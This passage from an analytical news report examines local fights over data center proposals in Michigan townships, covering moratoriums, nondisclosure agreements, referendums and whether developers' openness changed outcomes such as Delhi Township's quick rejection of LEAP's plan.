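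The hearing lasted seven hours, and the planning commission recommended against the rezoning. The township board adopted a six-month moratorium on November 20. On December 7, the day before the board was due to vote on the rezoning, the developers withdrew their application and said they would honor the moratorium. The township's attorney told Planet Detroit that the board could still have voted on the rezoning during the moratorium, although the site plan would have had to wait. By then, two planning commissions had opposed the project and more than 3,700 people had signed a petition against it.

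The secrecy was still an issue a year later. In November 2026, the Howell Township board told its attorney to draft an ordinance banning NDAs for officials, staff and contractors, according to WHMI's *Howell Twp Considers Ban on NDAs*. One trustee said the township could probably punish violations with up to 90 days in jail. The moratorium's latest extension was due to expire on November 20, and it is unclear whether the township extended it again or adopted permanent rules. The developers had not ruled out returning.

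### Mason: a fight over the rules

Mason, a few miles from Holt, was still in a dispute over data centers when LEAP announced the Delhi plan. The dispute began with the city's attempt to regulate them. In February 2026, the city council voted 5-2 for Ordinance 266, which created a zoning district for data centers and limited their size, location and noise. Opponents called the ordinance "dangerously inadequate," WKAR reported, and petitioned for a public vote on it.

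Petitioners in Mason submitted 755 valid signatures against the city's data center ordinance and needed 600, according to Baldori Law's *Mason Repeals Its M-3 Data Center Ordinance* (2026). The firm represents the group that organized the petition, but its account of the main events agrees with local news reports. The petition suspended the ordinance, and the city council repealed it 4-2 on March 16. Mayor Russell Whipple supported repeal because it left the council free to write new rules before November. He also said, "We're in chaos," according to FOX 47 News' *Mason City Council Votes to Repeal Data Center Ordinance* (2026).

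The developer's preferred site was nearly 400 acres of farmland in neighboring Vevay Township. The developer wanted to use Mason's utilities, so the city proposed a conditional transfer of the land from the township. City manager Deborah Stuart said the project would bring at least $500 million in taxable investment and more than double the city's tax base. The transfer agreement would have restored protections from the repealed ordinance, according to WKAR's *Mason data center proposal seeks conditional land transfer from Vevay Township* (2026).

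Vevay Township's board voted unanimously not to discuss a transfer. The city of Mason then backed the landowner's plan to seek annexation, which would move the land into the city. Stuart said the township could not oppose this because the two governments had already agreed that the land would be developed. She said that, out of respect for the township, the city had not discussed that agreement publicly (WKAR's *Mason supports annexation of Vevay Township land for data center* (2026)).

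The city's support weakened over the summer. In June, the council adopted stricter noise limits that residents had written. A week after residents demonstrated at the September town hall, Roth reported in *Mason to examine whether it can decline annexation* (2026) that the city would look into refusing the land even if the State Boundary Commission approved the annexation. In October, the city postponed a complete rewrite of its zoning ordinance until 2027, when new council members would be in office (Roth, *Mason postpones consideration of zoning rewrite until new City Council seated*, 2026).

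Some residents also tried to remove the mayor. The county clerk rejected their recall petitions, but they planned to continue (Bouffard, 2026, *Recall effort continues against city of Mason mayor*). The results of the November council races and of the recall election that Ferris faced are unclear. The annexation could take years.

People in Delhi Township could therefore have followed a bitter data center dispute next door for most of the year before LEAP's press conference, and those who did had reason to organize quickly.

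### Van Buren Township: a secret customer and an approval

Google's project in Van Buren Township, west of Detroit, succeeded even though the public did not know at first that Google was behind it. The developer, Panattoni, presented it as "Project Cannoli." The site was near Interstate 94, on land the township had already zoned for industry, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Van Buren Township's planning commission approved a preliminary site plan on February 11, 2026, after a meeting of nearly five hours. Planet Detroit reported the vote as 5-2, while CBS News reported it as 5-1. Planet Detroit also reported that 1,400 people had signed a petition raising concerns about the project. Some commissioners said they had no choice but to move the plan forward, according to WXYZ's *Data center plan heads to Van Buren Township board despite community opposition* (2026). State law largely supports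 them, because a township must approve a site plan that meets its ordinance.

Google confirmed its role in March, about a month after that vote, according to Michigan Public's *Google revealed as company behind hyperscale data center "Project Cannoli"* (2026). Opposition continued, and in May around 100 residents attended another five-hour meeting, this time about the project's electrical substation. They worried about noise, property values and the possible seizure of private land, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. The developers promised not to seize any property, and the commission gave the substation preliminary approval.

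NDAs caused concern here as well, although officials in Van Buren and Howell townships said the agreements had kept little or nothing from the public, according to Planet Detroit. Reggie Miller, a state representative from Van Buren Township, introduced a bill to bar officials from signing them. She said officials typically sign NDAs and are won over before residents hear of a project, and developers then press for fast approval.

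The township vote in October 2026 left Google on course to open its data center by late 2027. State regulators have approved its power contract, and the attorney general is seeking a rehearing, according to Michigan Public.

### Ypsilanti Township: limits on water and power

Ypsilanti Township, near Ann Arbor, is fighting a $1.2 billion computing center that the University of Michigan plans to build there with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. The township cannot stop the project by refusing a rezoning, because Michigan's constitution gives public universities considerable independence, which generally exempts them from local zoning.

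The township has instead tried to control the utilities the building needs. At its request, the local utility authority paused water and sewer service for new data centers in April 2026. In August, a week after the university confirmed the site, the township board approved a six-month moratorium on large utility structures (Braddock, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures*). The university's plan includes a substation that could supply 80,000 homes. The township's attorney, Doug Winters, told Bridge Michigan that the moratorium was "another tool that we're going to use."

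Township officials say the university has not been open about its plans. They also fear that the center's national security work could make the community a target. The university and its supporters expect 200 well-paid jobs, and the state's business development agency has pledged $100 million to prepare the site.

The moratoriums could delay the project, but it is unclear whether they could stop it. The moratorium on power structures will expire in February 2027 unless the board extends it, and the water pause will expire in April. DTE says it must provide service to everyone in the township, which suggests that it could contest a long refusal. Delhi Township was in a much stronger position because Lighthouse needed a rezoning from Delhi's board.

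### Meridian and Lowell townships: different choices in the same week

On May 19, Meridian Township voted unanimously for a moratorium, a day after Lowell Township, near Grand Rapids, rejected one 5-2. Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* describes both decisions.

Meridian had no proposal to consider. Its supervisor, Hendrickson, said that general sentiment in the community was against data centers and that he wanted rules in place in case a developer came. The six-month pause would have ended around November 19, and it is unclear whether the board renewed it.

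In Lowell Township, Microsoft was considering a $1 billion campus in a business park. Many residents asked for a moratorium, but the trustees instead formed a committee to draft a data center ordinance. One trustee who voted no, Andy Vander Ziel, said the township needed expert advice before deciding its next steps, which could still include a moratorium. Some of the audience booed and called for recalls. Four weeks later, county election officials approved seven recall petitions against three township officials, allowing organizers to collect signatures (Meyer, 2026, *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances*). It is unclear whether any of the petitions reached the ballot or whether Microsoft has decided to build.

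Some officials regretted going along with Microsoft's early secrecy. Jeff Milling, the supervisor of nearby Dorr Township, said of the NDA he had signed, "I'll never sign one again." The quotation appears in Hoodline's *Microsoft gag order shredded as West Michigan towns finally talk* (2026), which took it from another news site.

A township with no developer gives up little by adopting a moratorium, but Lowell's trustees risked losing a $1 billion investment. The two boards' votes are therefore weak evidence of how residents' views differed.

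### How common moratoriums are

Published counts of data center moratoriums in Michigan range from a few dozen to hundreds, though the highest is inferred from a reported share of local governments. *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory, lists 34 measures as of April 2026 and counts 29 of them as in force. But its table marks 15 as pending, and its notes describe several of those as active. The inventory also omits Delhi Township's moratorium, which the board probably adopted before the list's cutoff of April 29. In May, WKAR put the number at about 50 communities.

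In spring 2026, 39 percent of jurisdictions had a moratorium and another 33 percent were considering one, according to *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium*, from a survey by the University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP). Michigan has 1,856 counties, cities, villages and townships, so 39 percent would be more than 700, about 14 times WKAR's figure.

Journalists may well have missed some small townships, but it is hard to believe they missed more than 90 percent of all moratoriums. More likely, CLOSUP did not ask every local government the question. It is not established which ones it asked, but it might have asked only those where data centers had already come up.

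The survey's figures give some support to this explanation. About 40 percent of townships and cities reported a moratorium, compared with only about 14 percent of villages and counties. Villages and counties make up 18 percent of Michigan's local governments, so the statewide figure would have been about 36 percent if every government had answered. The reported figure was 39 percent, which means villages and counties had less weight in the results than their share of governments. Uneven response rates could also have caused this, so the figures don't prove the explanation.

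The survey is more useful for comparing places. Of jurisdictions with 10,001 to 30,000 people, Delhi Township's size group, 53 percent reported a moratorium, compared with 19 percent of those with fewer than 1,500. The share was highest, at 64 percent, in the southeast, where many of the large proposals are.

Local governments have kept adopting moratoriums since the survey. Garfield Township, near Traverse City, first created a formal procedure for them and then adopted a one-year pause in August, putting a small proposed data center on hold. Its supervisor said that other municipalities had lost in court after "knee-jerk moratoriums" (Milligan, 2026, *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers*). In November, Richland Township paused both data centers and battery storage (Penn, 2026, *Richland Township approves temporary bans on new data centers*). Alpena Township, in the state's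 northeast, also approved a one-year moratorium (The Alpena News, 2026, *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium*). Delhi Township's moratorium was therefore fairly ordinary, but it was much more unusual for its board to formally oppose a project that nobody had applied to build.

### What voters decided

In August 2026, about 90 percent of voters in Augusta Township, near Ypsilanti, overturned a rezoning for a $1 billion data center, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (2026). The township board had approved the rezoning in July 2025, and opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum. Wendy Taylor Albers, one of the petition's organizers, said she would have accepted whatever residents decided.

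Communities in other states voted on November 3, a week after the Delhi announcement. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data center construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). In Ohio, ten communities voted on bans on large data centers, and opponents of the centers won every vote (The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities*). It is unclear how each measure defined a large data center or how wide the margins were.

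The data center industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). The measure's terms and the vote share are unclear, so it is hard to tell whether voters welcomed data centers or objected to something in the measure.

These places are not a random sample, since measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, often because a developer has chosen a site nearby. But if voters in those places had been evenly divided, the industry should have won about half of the contests. The results make it likely that Delhi Township's voters would also have rejected the data center, but they can't be used to estimate the margin.

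Voters in Independence, Missouri, also recalled a councilman who had approved a data center, with 68 percent in favor, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Missouri City Overwhelmingly Vote to Recall Councilman* (2026). Figueroa Nogueira reported in August that Michigan residents had struggled to get similar recalls onto the ballot.

### Did openness make a difference?

Secrecy has angered people. In central Louisiana, a beekeeper living near a planned 300-acre data center asked why there was so little information about it, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Even the Michigan Chamber, which wants more data centers, accepts that "public trust cannot be built through secrecy." LEAP and Lighthouse had good reason to think people wanted more openness.

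But openness did not win Delhi Township's backers support, and Google went ahead despite its secrecy. The Van Buren site's main advantage was its industrial zoning, which left officials little room to refuse. The projects in Howell, Augusta and Delhi townships all needed a rezoning, and all three stalled or ended. The project near Mason, which needed a transfer or annexation of land, also stalled. Saline Township's data center is the exception, because its developer was refused a rezoning but got past the refusal by suing. There are few cases, and Delhi Township's is the only one where the backers went to the public first, so they cannot show how much openness alone helps or hurts.

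Delhi Township probably refused the data center so quickly because LEAP had not briefed its board first. Officials who learn of a $10 billion plan when the public does have put no work into it and have good reason to distance themselves from it. The township left LEAP within a day, whereas Howell Township's officials talked with developers for months and some were enthusiastic. But official support did not save the projects elsewhere. Voters overturned the Augusta Township board's approval of a data center, and Mason's leaders had to repeal their own ordinance. If LEAP had briefed the Delhi board first, it might have gained a few months and a more polite hearing, but residents could still have forced a referendum on any rezoning.

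The lack of detail hurt the Delhi Township proposal less than one might expect. Residents of Van Buren Township saw a site plan, heard long presentations from the developers and eventually learned that Google was involved, and many still objected. More detail in Delhi Township would have answered some questions about water and noise, but it would also have given opponents more to criticize.

The approaching election explains the opposition even less well. Howell Township residents packed a seven-hour hearing in September 2025, more than a year before the 2026 election, and most Delhi trustees' terms ran to 2028. The campaign may have drawn more attention to LEAP's announcement and encouraged candidates to attend the meeting, but it could hardly have created opposition that had already appeared in so many other places.

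Opposition to data centers themselves is the best-supported explanation for the outcome. It fits the votes in Augusta Township and Ohio, and it explains why people objected under different circumstances, regardless of whether officials had signed NDAs or the end user was known. Some of this opposition is conditional, however. The Mason petitioners said they wanted a stronger ordinance, which implies that some of them might have accepted a data center under strict rules. LEAP's advisory group was meant to find such conditions but never had the chance to do so.

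Openness did bring the conflict forward to a point when it was still easy to give up. In Howell Township, five months passed between the first talks and the public notice, and by then the developers had filed an application and landowners were expecting to sell. Lighthouse got its answer in three days. A quick answer has some value to a developer because, as the energy consultant Douglas Jester told a forum that Bridge Michigan covered, companies often pitch several communities and proceed where approval looks quickest. It also spared residents a year of fighting.

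A fairer test of openness would need a developer who told residents and officials at the same time, named the end user, and chose land already zoned for industry. LEAP and Lighthouse met none of these conditions fully, although the board heard the news on the same day as the public. However, a developer on industrial land would have less reason to ask for the community's consent because it would need that consent less.
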